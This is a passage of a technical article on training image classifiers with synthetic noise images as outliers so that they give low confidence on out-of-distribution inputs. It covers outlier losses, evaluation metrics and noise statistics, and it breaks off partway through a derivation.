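# Synthetic noise images as training outliers for low-confidence image classifiers

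## Teaching an image classifier to be unsure

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. A network built to tell ten kinds of animal and vehicle apart will give one of those ten answers even for a page of handwriting or television static, often with high probability. This matters when mistakes have serious consequences. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a diagnosis system that encounters a new disease and confidently classifies it as a known one.

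One remedy is to train the network on labelled pictures together with training outliers, which are pictures that belong to none of the classes. The network learns to spread its probability evenly over all classes for these outliers. The easiest to produce are synthetic: random pixel values, photographs with their pixels shuffled, blurred versions of both, and training images damaged until nobody could recognise the object. Published results seem to conflict on whether a network with low confidence on such pictures also has low confidence on photographs of unfamiliar things.

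### Confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images

For an image $x$ and $K$ classes, the last layer of the network computes $K$ numbers $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x) + \exp f_2(x) + \dots + \exp f_K(x)}$$

The classifier's confidence on $x$ is the largest of these probabilities. Its minimum is $1/K$, which occurs only when all classes get the same probability (the uniform prediction). Because of the exponential, modest differences between logits produce large differences in probability. For example, with ten classes, if the top logit is 3 above the other nine and those nine are equal, the top class gets a probability of 0.69. If the gap is 5, it gets 0.94.

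In-distribution images are similar in kind to the training images and belong to the classes the network learned to label. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images belong to none of those classes or come from another source. The standard small-scale benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes such as automobiles and trucks. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, noise is far from the training data, while photographs from CIFAR-100, a related set with a hundred other classes, are close to it and harder to distinguish from it.

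Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x)$ for an image $x$ with correct label $y$, averaged over the labelled images. This loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct labels. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) points out that no finite set of logits reaches the minimum, so the gap between the correct logit and the rest tends to keep growing. The loss has no term for any other image, so the network's output on those images is a by-product of the features that separated the training classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier, which may confidently label an airplane a dog if the airplane shares whatever feature distinguished dogs from cats. The paper also describes a network that was trained on airplanes,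 cats and trucks and then shown dogs. Its internal features for dogs and cats overlapped so heavily that a detector based on distances between features did little better than guessing.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Better networks still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, using confidence and other scores computed from the logits. A threshold that accepted 95% of the ImageNet photographs also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the OOD images.

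A ReLU network, a very common type, is built from linear layers and units that replace negative values by zero, so its logits are affine (linear plus a constant) within each of finitely many regions of input space. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that, under a very weak condition on the weights, scaling almost any input $x$ by a factor $\alpha$ drives the confidence on $\alpha x$ to 1 as $\alpha$ grows. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) gives the intuition that scaling eventually carries the input into an outermost region, where the differences between the logits keep growing. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and a large enough $\alpha$ takes them out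 of that range.

Limiting images to the allowed pixel range gives less protection against overconfidence than one might hope. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then projected them back into the allowed range. The network still gave more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that changing the architecture by adding a suitable extra class solves the problem for unbounded inputs. For images within the allowed range, changing the training data is more direct.

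### The two-part loss

If ordinary training has no term for unfamiliar images, one can add it. Choose a source $p_{\text{out}}$ of images that show none of the classes, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\text{out}}}\big[L_{\text{out}}(z)\big]$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy on $N$ labelled images. The second is the outlier loss, which rises with the classifier's confidence on the training outliers and is weighted by $\lambda$. Hein and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) used real photographs as outliers. They chose $\lambda = 0.5$ for images, a value that left classification accuracy almost unchanged.

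The two groups also chose different outlier losses. Hein and colleagues take the maximal log confidence,

$$L_{\text{out}}(z) = \max_{k}\, \log p_k(z),$$

which is simply the logarithm of the confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues take the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution,

$$L_{\text{out}}(z) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z).$$

*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) uses an earlier version, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction, which is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. This divergence differs from the cross-entropy only by the constant $\log K$, so it trains the network in exactly the same way.

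Take $K = 10$ and an outlier on which the network has confidence 0.825. That happens to be the average confidence Hein and colleagues measured when they showed noise to an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. Suppose the remaining 0.175 is spread evenly, about 0.0194 for each of the other nine classes. The cross-entropy to uniform is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{10}\left(\log 0.825 + 9\log 0.0194\right) \approx 3.57,$$

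with natural logarithms. The lowest possible value is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, at the uniform prediction, so training can remove about 1.26.

For cross-entropy against any target distribution $q$, the derivative with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - q_k$. The target for outliers is uniform, so the derivative is $p_k - 1/K$. In the example, this is $+0.725$ for the leading logit and about $-0.081$ for each of the other nine. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the leading logit and raises the rest. An outlier that already gets probability 0.1 for every class contributes nothing further, because its gradient is zero.

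The maximal log confidence instead has a derivative of $1 - p_k$ for the largest logit and $-p_k$ for each of the others. The table compares the two losses for ten classes, where the nine classes other than the most likely one always have equal probabilities.

| Confidence | Cross-entropy to uniform | Gradient on leading logit | Maximal log confidence | Gradient on leading logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
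| 0.999 | 8.19 | 0.899 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.825 | 3.57 | 0.725 | −0.192 | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 0.400 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 2.34 | 0.100 | −1.609 | 0.800 |

The cross-entropy has its largest gradient on the outliers that the network classifies most confidently, and this gradient shrinks smoothly to zero as the prediction approaches uniform. The log confidence has almost no gradient on an outlier when the network is already certain, and its gradient stays large right up to the uniform prediction, where all classes tie for the highest probability. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, compare the two losses, note that both have their minimum at the uniform prediction, and call the difference typically minor in practice, though in theory the log confidence looks seriously weaker. It probably helps that Hein and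 colleagues trained with outliers throughout, so the network had little chance to become certain about them.

The cross-entropy version has become the usual one. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), for example, applies it to photographs of plant diseases. *AOE* (2026) argues that training a classifier to give outliers fully uniform predictions also shrinks the differences between classes that a detector could use, and that a milder target would better separate outliers from normal images.

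What would a network learn if it minimised the two-part loss perfectly? Bitterwolf and colleagues worked this out in 2022 for the cross-entropy version. Write $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ for the probability that an image $x$ came from the labelled data and not from the outlier source. The ideal prediction for class $y$ is

$$p(\text{in}\mid x)\; p(y\mid x,\text{in}) + \big(1-p(\text{in}\mid x)\big)\,\frac{1}{K}.$$

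Under this formula, the network should mix its ordinary answer with the uniform one, in proportion to how likely the image is to be an outlier. The formula covers only images that one of the two sources could produce. For any other image, the loss does not determine the output, which depends on how the network generalises. The formula also combines two kinds of doubt in one number: whether the image is an outlier and which class it belongs to. With ten classes, an image that plainly shows a cat but has an even chance of being an outlier gets confidence 0.55, while one that is certainly in-distribution but could equally be a cat or a dog gets 0.5. Li and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet networks also give low confidence to photographs with several correct labels, and that uncertainty scores separate these from OOD photographs only weakly.

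### Measuring whether it worked

Papers on this topic often report the mean maximal confidence (MMC), which is the confidence averaged over a set of images. On OOD images, a lower MMC is better, and the minimum is $1/K$ for $K$ classes. An MMC of 0.1 is therefore the best possible score with ten classes, but ten times the minimum with a hundred.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen in-distribution image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD image, with ties counted as one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the images rank by confidence, so a network can have a bad MMC and a good AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 77% on Gaussian noise, which is far too high for images that contain no object, but its AUROC was 0.97 because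 its confidence was even higher on nearly all the real photographs.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images accepted at a single threshold, set so that 95% of in-distribution images are accepted. Lower is better. Hein and colleagues use this definition, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Lee and colleagues report one minus this value, which they call the true negative rate.

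Hendrycks and colleagues instead treat the OOD images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of *in-distribution* images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) does the same, so both conventions are still in use. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that AUROC is the same under both, provided the sign of the score is also flipped, but FPR95 is not. If 95 of 100 in-distribution images have confidence 0.99 and 5 have 0.3, while 90 of 100 OOD images have confidence 0.2 and 10 have 0.995, the AUROC is 0.90. With in-distribution images as the positive class, accepting the 95 at 0.99 also lets through 10 OOD images, so FPR95 is 0.10. With OOD images as the positive class, catching 95 of them means rejecting everything up to 0.995, including every in-distribution image, so FPR95 is 1.00. FPR95 figures from different papers therefore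 can't be compared without checking which definition each one uses.

### Why noise, and what CEDA is

The two-part loss needs a source of outliers, but the set of all images that show none of the classes is too large to sample. Hein and colleagues required only a source that one can be sure does not overlap with the classes. Noise meets that condition because it almost never resembles a photograph. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance that all of them fall within 0.1 of the corresponding values in a given photograph is at most $0.2^{3072}$, or about 1 in $10^{2147}$. Even with a quadrillion different photographs, the chance of coming that close to any of them is at most about 1 in $10^{2132}$.

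Noise is also free, and a few lines of code can generate as much as training needs. Nobody has to collect it, license it, or search it for images that belong to the training classes. Photographs do need that search. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from their web collection, but Bitterwolf and colleagues noticed in 2020 that a collection filtered this way still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. With noise, the designer also doesn't have to guess which unfamiliar objects will turn up later, which is why Hein and colleagues call their choice agnostic.

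They named the resulting method confidence enhancing data augmentation, or CEDA: the two-part loss with the maximal log confidence as outlier loss and noise images as training outliers. For every batch of $B$ labelled images, training adds $\lambda B$ noise images, so that with $\lambda = 1$ half of what the network processes is noise. The noise is a blurred mixture of uniform noise and pixel-shuffled training images. The architecture stays as it was. (Bitterwolf and colleagues later used the name CEDA for the same loss with photographs as outliers; here it always means the version with noise.)

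On the noise itself, CEDA lowered the MMC to its floor for both networks, from 0.825 to 0.100 for CIFAR-10 and to 0.010 for CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-10 network, AUROC on noise rose from 0.827 to 1.000 and FPR95 dropped from 0.818 to zero. Test error stayed at 8.87% on CIFAR-10 but rose slightly on CIFAR-100, from 31.97% to 32.74%. Hein and colleagues generated the test noise by the same recipe as the training noise, so these figures measure how well the network fitted its outliers. Measuring carry-over, meaning lower confidence on kinds of images absent from the outliers, requires other test images, and the expected result depends on how the noise is made.

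## How the noise images are made and what they keep of real photographs

A photograph differs measurably from television static. Its pixel values have an uneven histogram. For example, a picture of a beach has many light blues and hardly any purples. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Much of the contrast comes from broad, gradual changes in brightness, and the power spectrum measures how much. A photograph also has sharp edges, some of which outline objects. Every method of making noise images removes the objects, because an outlier that still showed a cat would train the network to be less confident about cats. The methods differ in which of the other properties they keep, and a network can learn to recognise noise by any property that is missing.

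### The power spectrum of photographs

The Fourier transform represents a greyscale image as a sum of waves of brightness. Each wave has a direction, a frequency (the number of cycles that fit across the image), an amplitude and a phase, which sets the position of its crests. The power spectrum gives the squared amplitude at each frequency. By Parseval's theorem, these powers add up to the variance of the pixel values, so the spectrum shows how the image's contrast divides between coarse and fine detail.

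Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, measured the spectra of six black-and-white photographs from England and Greece without buildings, roads or other artificial objects. After correction for blur from the lens and the developing process, the amplitude in all six fell roughly as $1/f$ with frequency $f$, so the power fell roughly as $1/f^2$. White noise, in which every pixel is independent, has a flat spectrum. Field warned that this small sample might be biased and that some scenes, such as a field of grass or the night sky, do not follow the rule.

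There is a good reason to expect $1/f^2$ as a rough average. Suppose that the amount of contrast in a scene does not depend on the distance from which one views it. Stepping back shifts all detail to higher frequencies, so the energy between $f$ and $nf$ must be the same for every $f$:

$$\int_{f}^{nf} g(r)\, 2\pi r \, dr = K$$

Here $g(r)$ is the power at frequency $r$, and $2\pi r$ is the circumference of the ring that contains waves of that frequency in all directions. The solution is $g(r) = k/r^2$, which makes the integral $2\pi k \log n$, independent of $f$. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, called this invariance to scale perhaps the most notable property of natural images.

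An octave is a doubling of frequency. With power $1/f^2$, every octave has the same energy. With a flat spectrum, as in white noise, each octave has four times the energy of the previous one, because it covers a ring of frequencies twice as long and twice as wide. In a 32 × 32 pixel image, the frequencies from 1 to 16 cycles span four octaves. An ideal $1/f^2$ image has a quarter of its energy in each, while white noise has 75% in the finest octave and 1% in the coarsest.

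### Pixels drawn independently

To make uniform noise, a program draws each of the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The values have mean 0.5 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.289$, and neighbouring values differ on average by a third of the full range. Only the allowed range of values comes from photographs.

Gaussian noise is drawn from a normal distribution, but the mean and variance differ between papers. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses mean 0.5 and variance 1, then clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping turns the 62% of draws that fall outside this range into exact zeros and ones, and reduces the standard deviation to about 0.43. *On Mixup Training* (2019) instead gives the noise the same mean and variance as the real photographs in the training set.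 Confidences that different papers report on "Gaussian noise" may therefore refer to images that look quite different.

The most extreme noise uses only two values. Hendrycks and colleagues set each color value in a pixel to −1 or 1 with equal probability (Rademacher noise), or to 0 or 1 for networks whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 (Bernoulli noise). With zeros and ones, every pixel is black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow, and the standard deviation is 0.5, the highest possible for values between 0 and 1.

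All three kinds have a flat power spectrum and no correlation between neighbours. Only their histograms differ.

### Permuted pixels

A program permutes the pixels of a photograph by listing all 1,024 of them, shuffling the list and writing it back into the 32 × 32 grid. If the red, green and blue values of each pixel stay together, the image keeps the same amount of each colour, so a shuffled photograph of a beach has as much light blue as the original.

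The histogram is also all that survives. The expected correlation between neighbours is $-1/1023$, which is zero for practical purposes. Because the pixel values are the same, their variance and hence the total power are the same too, but the shuffle spreads that power evenly over all frequencies on average. A network that separates permuted photographs from intact ones must therefore rely on how the pixels are arranged, since colour and contrast are identical. (Shuffling larger patches keeps the edges and textures inside each patch, which makes it a milder kind of damage.)

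### Smooth noise

Hein and colleagues wanted outliers with more low-frequency structure than raw noise has. Their recipe for CEDA has three steps:

1. Make half of the images by permuting the pixels of training images, and the other half from uniform noise.
2. Blur each image with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is between 1.0 and 2.5 pixels.
3. Rescale the values of each image so that they again span the range from 0 to 1.

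The filter replaces each value by a weighted average of the values around it. At $\sigma = 1.0$, the pixel itself has a weight of about 0.16 and each of its four nearest neighbours about 0.10. Averaging independent values makes them less variable. The Gaussian weights reduce the variance as much as a plain average over $4\pi\sigma^2$ pixels would, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of $2\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma$. Averaging also makes neighbours similar, because the filter computes their new values from largely the same pixels. The correlation between two values at a distance of $d$ pixels becomes

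$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{4\sigma^2}\right).$$

For uniform noise, this gives:

| | Unfiltered | $\sigma = 1.0$ | $\sigma = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in an equivalent plain average | 1 | 12.6 | 78.5 |
| Standard deviation before rescaling | 0.289 | 0.081 | 0.033 |
| Correlation of direct neighbours | 0 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Correlation at 4 pixels | 0 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

The third step stretches the values to the full range to offset the drop in contrast. Without it, nearly all values at $\sigma = 2.5$ lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the image is almost plain grey, and a network could identify it by its low contrast alone. The stretch roughly doubles the contrast at $\sigma = 1.0$ and multiplies it by about five at $\sigma = 2.5$. It is linear, so it does not affect the correlations.

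The filter also changes the histogram. Averaging many independent values produces a roughly bell-shaped distribution whatever the original distribution was, so the half of the permuted photographs that are blurred lose most of the histogram information that permutation had preserved. They mostly keep their average colour, so a permuted beach becomes a field of soft, bluish clouds. Blurred uniform noise becomes softly coloured clouds around a neutral grey.

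Blurring an image $N$ pixels wide multiplies the power at $k$ cycles per image by $\exp(-4\pi^2\sigma^2k^2/N^2)$. At high frequencies, this factor falls much more steeply than the $1/f^2$ power spectrum of photographs. The next table gives the share of energy in each octave for $N = 32$.

| Image | 1–2 cycles | 2–4 cycles | 4–8 cycles | 8–16 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal photograph ($1/f^2$) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
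| Unfiltered noise | 1% | 5% | 19% | 75% |
| Smooth noise, $\sigma = 1.0$ | 11% | 33% | 47% | 9% |
| Smooth noise, $\sigma = 2.5$ | 51% | 46% | 3% | 0% |

Raw noise has far more fine detail than a photograph. Smoothing the noise brings its coarse structure closer to a photograph's, but at $\sigma = 2.5$ the finest octave is practically empty, while a photograph has edges and texture there.

Hein and colleagues also tried adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), a version of the method in which the noise changes during training. For each smooth noise image, the algorithm searches for a nearby image on which the current network is as confident as possible, and trains the network on that image instead. The search can change each pixel value by up to 0.3, in 40 steps of 0.0075. The added pattern depends on the network, so its statistics are not fixed. In the examples Hein and colleagues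 show, the changed images still have no structure resembling the training photographs.

### Blobs

Unlike smooth noise, the blobs of Hendrycks and colleagues have edges. They are computer-generated, irregular shapes with definite borders. A simple way to make such shapes is to blur two-valued noise, which joins neighbouring pixels into patches, and then set every value below a threshold to zero, which gives the patches a sharp outline. Blobs therefore have correlated neighbouring pixels and some fine detail, concentrated at the borders, but they lack the texture, shading and variety of scale of a photograph.

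### Noise with the spectrum of photographs

Another method gives noise a spectrum like that of real photographs directly. It takes the Fourier transform of white noise, multiplies each amplitude by $1/f$, and transforms the result back into an image. This produces cloudy patterns with detail at all scales. In a 32 × 32 image with power exactly $1/f^2$, the correlation between adjacent pixels is about 0.7, which is lower than in smooth noise because a substantial share of the energy remains in fine detail.

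Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, used a more varied version, with amplitudes proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|f_x|^a + |f_y|^b},$$

where $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the horizontal and vertical frequencies and the program draws $a$ and $b$ for each image between 0.5 and 3.5. Some images are therefore much smoother than others, and horizontal and vertical structures are more common than diagonal ones, as in many photographs. For colour, the program picks three random perpendicular directions in colour space and generates separate noise along each.

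Phase scrambling takes the spectrum from a particular photograph. The program computes the photograph's Fourier transform, keeps every amplitude, replaces the phases with those of a noise image, and transforms back. Some pixel values then fall outside the allowed range, so a final step clips or rescales them. Before that step, the image has exactly the same power spectrum as the photograph. It also has the same average correlations between pixels at any distance, because the spectrum determines them. The histogram of pixel values usually becomes roughly bell-shaped.

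An edge disappears under this treatment because it depends on phases. Take a row of pixels that alternates between a dark and a bright stretch. As a sum of waves, this pattern is

$$\sin x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5x + \dots$$

The waves' amplitudes fall as $1/f$, as in Field's photographs. All the waves rise through zero together at $x = 0$, so their sum jumps from dark to bright there. Shifting each wave sideways by a random amount doesn't change its amplitude, but the rises no longer coincide, and the sum has ripples instead of the jump.

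A phase-scrambled photograph may still contain some evidence about its class. In *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization*, Loschky and Larson (2008) tested the hypothesis that amplitudes without location do not help distinguish a highway from a street, but could help distinguish natural scenes from man-made ones. If the hypothesis is correct, whether scrambled photographs are safe as outliers depends on the classes. For a network that sorts pictures into "natural" and "man-made", the uniform prediction could be the wrong target for some scrambled photographs.

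### Adding edges and colours back

Baradad and colleagues generated images that imitate several properties of photographs at once. For their "dead leaves" images, a program places simple shapes such as circles, triangles and squares at random positions until they cover the canvas. The sizes follow an exponential distribution, so small shapes are more common than large ones. Later shapes partly hide earlier ones, much as near objects hide far ones in a photograph. The images have sharp edges and a power spectrum that falls off much like that of photographs, but they contain no recognisable objects beyond the shapes themselves.

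Another of their generators begins with noise and adjusts its wavelet coefficients, which measure local contrast at a given place, scale and orientation. In photographs, most of these coefficients are close to zero and a few are large, because smooth surfaces fill most of the picture and edges are rare. The program draws the target distribution for the coefficients from a family with this shape,

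$$p(c) \propto \exp\!\left(-\left(|c|/\alpha\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

with $\beta$ between 0.4 and 0.8. (A normal distribution has $\beta = 2$ and far fewer extreme values for the same variance.) It then repeatedly adjusts the image until its coefficients fit. A separate step can impose a colour histogram made of 3 to 22 random colours in random proportions, in place of the even spread of colours in uniform noise.

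The table compares all these images with photographs. Apart from the photographs, none of them contains an object from the training classes.

| Images | Histogram of pixel values | Correlation of neighbours | Power spectrum | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Uneven, varies by picture | High | Roughly $1/f^2$ | Yes |
| Uniform noise | Flat | 0 | Flat | No |
| Gaussian noise | Bell-shaped; spikes at 0 and 1 if clipped | 0 | Flat | No |
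| Two-valued noise | Two spikes | 0 | Flat | No |
| Permuted pixels | Same as the source photograph | About 0 | Flat | No |
| Smooth noise | Roughly bell-shaped | 0.78 to 0.96 | Mostly low frequencies, steep cut-off | No |
| Blobs | Depends on the threshold | High | Mostly low frequencies, some high | Yes |
| $1/f$ noise | Roughly bell-shaped | About 0.7 at 32 × 32 | $1/f^2$ | No |
| Phase-scrambled photographs | Roughly bell-shaped | Same as the source photograph | Same as the source photograph | No |
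| Dead leaves | Set by the shapes' colours | High | Similar to photographs | Yes |

The table lists each property separately, but a network processes them all together. Images with permuted pixels match photographs in their histograms, and phase-scrambled images match them in their spectra, but both differ from photographs in everything that depends on edges.

### Outliers for training and images for testing

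Hein and colleagues blurred all the noise they used to train networks with CEDA and ACET, so measuring these networks' confidence on unblurred noise is a small test of whether low confidence carries over to a kind of noise not used in training.

Hendrycks and colleagues did not train on synthetic images in their main runs. They chose the weight $\lambda$ of the outlier loss using validation data that included uniform noise and several kinds of damaged training images. They used Gaussian noise, two-valued noise and blobs only for testing, so their noise results are more informative than a test on noise made the same way as the training images would be. However, the uniform noise they used to choose $\lambda$ is closely related to the test noise.

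In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) assembled 5,879 photographs that they had individually checked for objects from the ImageNet classes, and paired them with synthetic "OOD unit-tests". These are named after software tests that check one small function at a time. Each kind of synthetic image tests for a specific weakness that might matter in practice, for example when a camera fails. Many detectors had trouble with these supposedly easy images, particularly some that worked well on photographs.

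*ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million pictures from an industrial food-sorting machine, comes with 25 kinds of synthetic test images and 500 examples of each. They include uniform, Gaussian and Rademacher noise, permuted pixels with and without smoothing, blobs, and much simpler images that are plain black, plain white, a single colour or striped. Some are specific to the machine, which photographs falling objects against a blue backlight. These images have a blue background with a random triangle, quadrangle, pentagon, octagon or ellipse in a colour from a limited range. They share their background and layout with the training pictures, unlike the general kinds of noise image. Of the 22 detectors in the study, only two dealt effectively with the synthetic images and with photographs from unrelated collections, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar objects. These detectors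 were not trained on noise outliers, so the result shows that noise is still a useful test, but not how well CEDA would do.

Baradad and colleagues had the opposite purpose from outlier training: they wanted a network to learn useful features from synthetic images, so that it would need fewer real ones. They trained a network on 1.3 million generated images with a contrastive loss, which rewards similar features for two altered views of the same image and different features for different images. They then kept the features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on photographs from a hundred ImageNet classes. Its accuracy depended strongly on the images that had shaped the features:

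| Images used to train the features | Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|
| None (random network) | 10.8% |
| Dead leaves | 38.3% |
| Noise with matched spectrum, colours and wavelet statistics | 56.0% |
| Mixture of four synthetic kinds | 60.7% |
| Photographs of places | 76.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 86.1% |

Baradad and colleagues concluded that training images must be diverse and share certain structural properties with photographs, but need not be real. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) continues this line of work with a "procedural warm-up" for vision transformers, a newer type of network.

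These accuracies measure how well networks learn features from the images, so they do not show how well the images would work as training outliers. They do suggest that the richer synthetic images share much more with photographs than smooth noise does. A network trained to be unsure about the richer images could not tell them from photographs by a missing octave or a bell-shaped histogram, and would probably have to learn something more specific about real scenes.

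## Why a network separates noise from photographs so easily

CEDA's perfect AUROC on its own noise requires the network to learn very little about what photographs look like. One number per image is enough to tell uniform noise from photographs, and a network can compute that number with a single filter.

### Differences between neighbouring pixels

Take a 32 × 32 colour image, subtract each value from its right-hand neighbour in the same colour channel, square the differences and average them:

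$$D = \frac{1}{2976}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\sum_{j=1}^{31}\left(x_{c,i,j+1}-x_{c,i,j}\right)^2$$

In uniform noise, the two values in each difference are independent and have variance 1/12, so the expected squared difference is $1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6$, or about 0.167. A single squared difference varies a lot (its variance is 7/180), but $D$ averages 2,976 of them. Its standard deviation across noise images is therefore only about 0.004, even allowing for the pixels that neighbouring differences share.

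For any image, $D$ is approximately $2s^2(1-\rho)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the pixel values and $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbours. Lee and Lee (2023), in *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, give the standard deviation that papers commonly use for CIFAR-10, about 0.20 in each channel, but note that their own calculation gave different values. The standard deviation pooled over the whole training set is closer to 0.25. Even with $s = 0.25$ and a correlation of only 0.7, as in an ideal $1/f^2$ image, $D$ is about 0.04, which is 30 standard deviations below the noise value of 1/6. An image with $s = 0.20$ in every channel cannot reach 1/6, because $D$ is at most about $4s^2 = 0.16$, even if neighbours always take opposite values.

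Permuted photographs are slightly harder to separate from intact ones. Their $D$ is about $2s^2$, or 0.08 at $s = 0.20$, so a permuted photograph with low contrast can have the same $D$ as an intact one with high contrast. Dividing $D$ by $2s^2$ removes the effect of contrast. The result is within about 0.03 of 1 for any image with independent pixels, and 0.3 or less for a photograph whose neighbouring pixels have a correlation of at least 0.7.

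A convolutional network can measure something very similar in its first layer. A filter with weights $-1$ and $+1$ computes the difference between neighbours. Two ReLU units, one for the difference and one for its negative, add up to the absolute difference. Average pooling then gives the mean absolute difference, which is 1/3 for uniform noise and at most about 0.19 for photographs with the values above. A small patch of the image is enough, because $D$ has a standard deviation of 0.017 in an 8 × 8 patch of uniform noise, which puts a typical patch seven standard deviations from a typical photograph.

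To lower the confidence on noise, the network also has to use this measurement. Suppose that all training photographs have a mean absolute difference below 0.2. A unit $m$ that outputs the excess over 0.2 is then 0 for every photograph and about 0.13 for noise. If each class feature $g$ in a later layer becomes

$$\max(0,\; g - 100\,m),$$

noise switches off every class feature with a value below 13. All logits then fall back to the same constant, and the prediction is exactly uniform. For photographs, nothing changes. This construction proves that a network can push the outlier loss to its floor without changing its output for a single photograph, whether of a familiar or an unfamiliar object. It does not prove that trained networks do this.

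There is some evidence that networks hardly need to learn this separation. Lee and Lee plotted the features in the second-to-last layer of a network for 50 noise images, 50 photographs from each CIFAR-10 class and 50 from one CIFAR-100 class. The noise images formed a single cluster, apart from all the classes, while the CIFAR-100 photographs were scattered among the classes. The noise cluster also appeared in a network that had never trained on noise. The plots are only suggestive because they use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and can exaggerate gaps. If they are accurate, the outlier loss only has to change the output for one compact cluster, which contains few photographs of unknown objects.

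### What gives smooth noise away

Hein and colleagues trained on smooth noise, which the neighbouring-pixel test can't separate from photographs. After blurring and rescaling, $D$ is about 0.011 at $\sigma = 1.0$ and 0.002 at $\sigma = 2.5$, both well within the range of photographs.

Smooth noise still lacks fine detail, which is a strong cue. A filter that responds to fine detail responds unusually weakly to smooth noise, but unusually strongly to raw noise.

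Smooth noise also lacks edges, so it produces far fewer extreme filter responses than photographs do. The responses of any linear filter to blurred noise are close to normally distributed, for the same reason as the pixel values. Baradad and colleagues imitated photographs with a family of distributions in which $\beta = 0.8$ is the value closest to normal in their range. Even at that value, about 0.6% of responses lie more than four standard deviations from zero, which is about 17 of the 2,976 neighbour differences in a small colour image, compared with an expected 0.2 for a normal distribution.

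A network can detect this with a unit that has the same filter as before and a negative bias, so that it responds only to large differences. The unit detects sharp edges anywhere in the image, whether they outline a car, a cat or a kangaroo, so a photograph of an unknown animal passes this test as easily as a photograph from the training set.

### The ideal output of the two-part loss

If simple cues are enough to recognise the noise, does the loss nevertheless reward a network for learning more? One can answer this by working out the ideal prediction. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of training images at $x$, $p_{\text{noise}}(x)$ the density of noise images, and $p(k\mid x)$ the true class probabilities. With the cross-entropy to uniform as outlier loss, the contribution of $x$ to the expected loss for a prediction $q$ is

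$$-\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\sum_{k} p(k\mid x)\log q_k \;-\; \lambda\, p_{\text{noise}}(x)\sum_{k}\frac{1}{K}\log q_k .$$

Both sums contain $\log q_k$, so they combine into $-\sum_k w_k \log q_k$ with weights

$$w_k = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k\mid x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{noise}}(x)/K .$$

The probabilities $q_k$ must add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for this constraint, the minimum satisfies $w_k/q_k = \mu$ for every class, so each $q_k$ is proportional to $w_k$. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives

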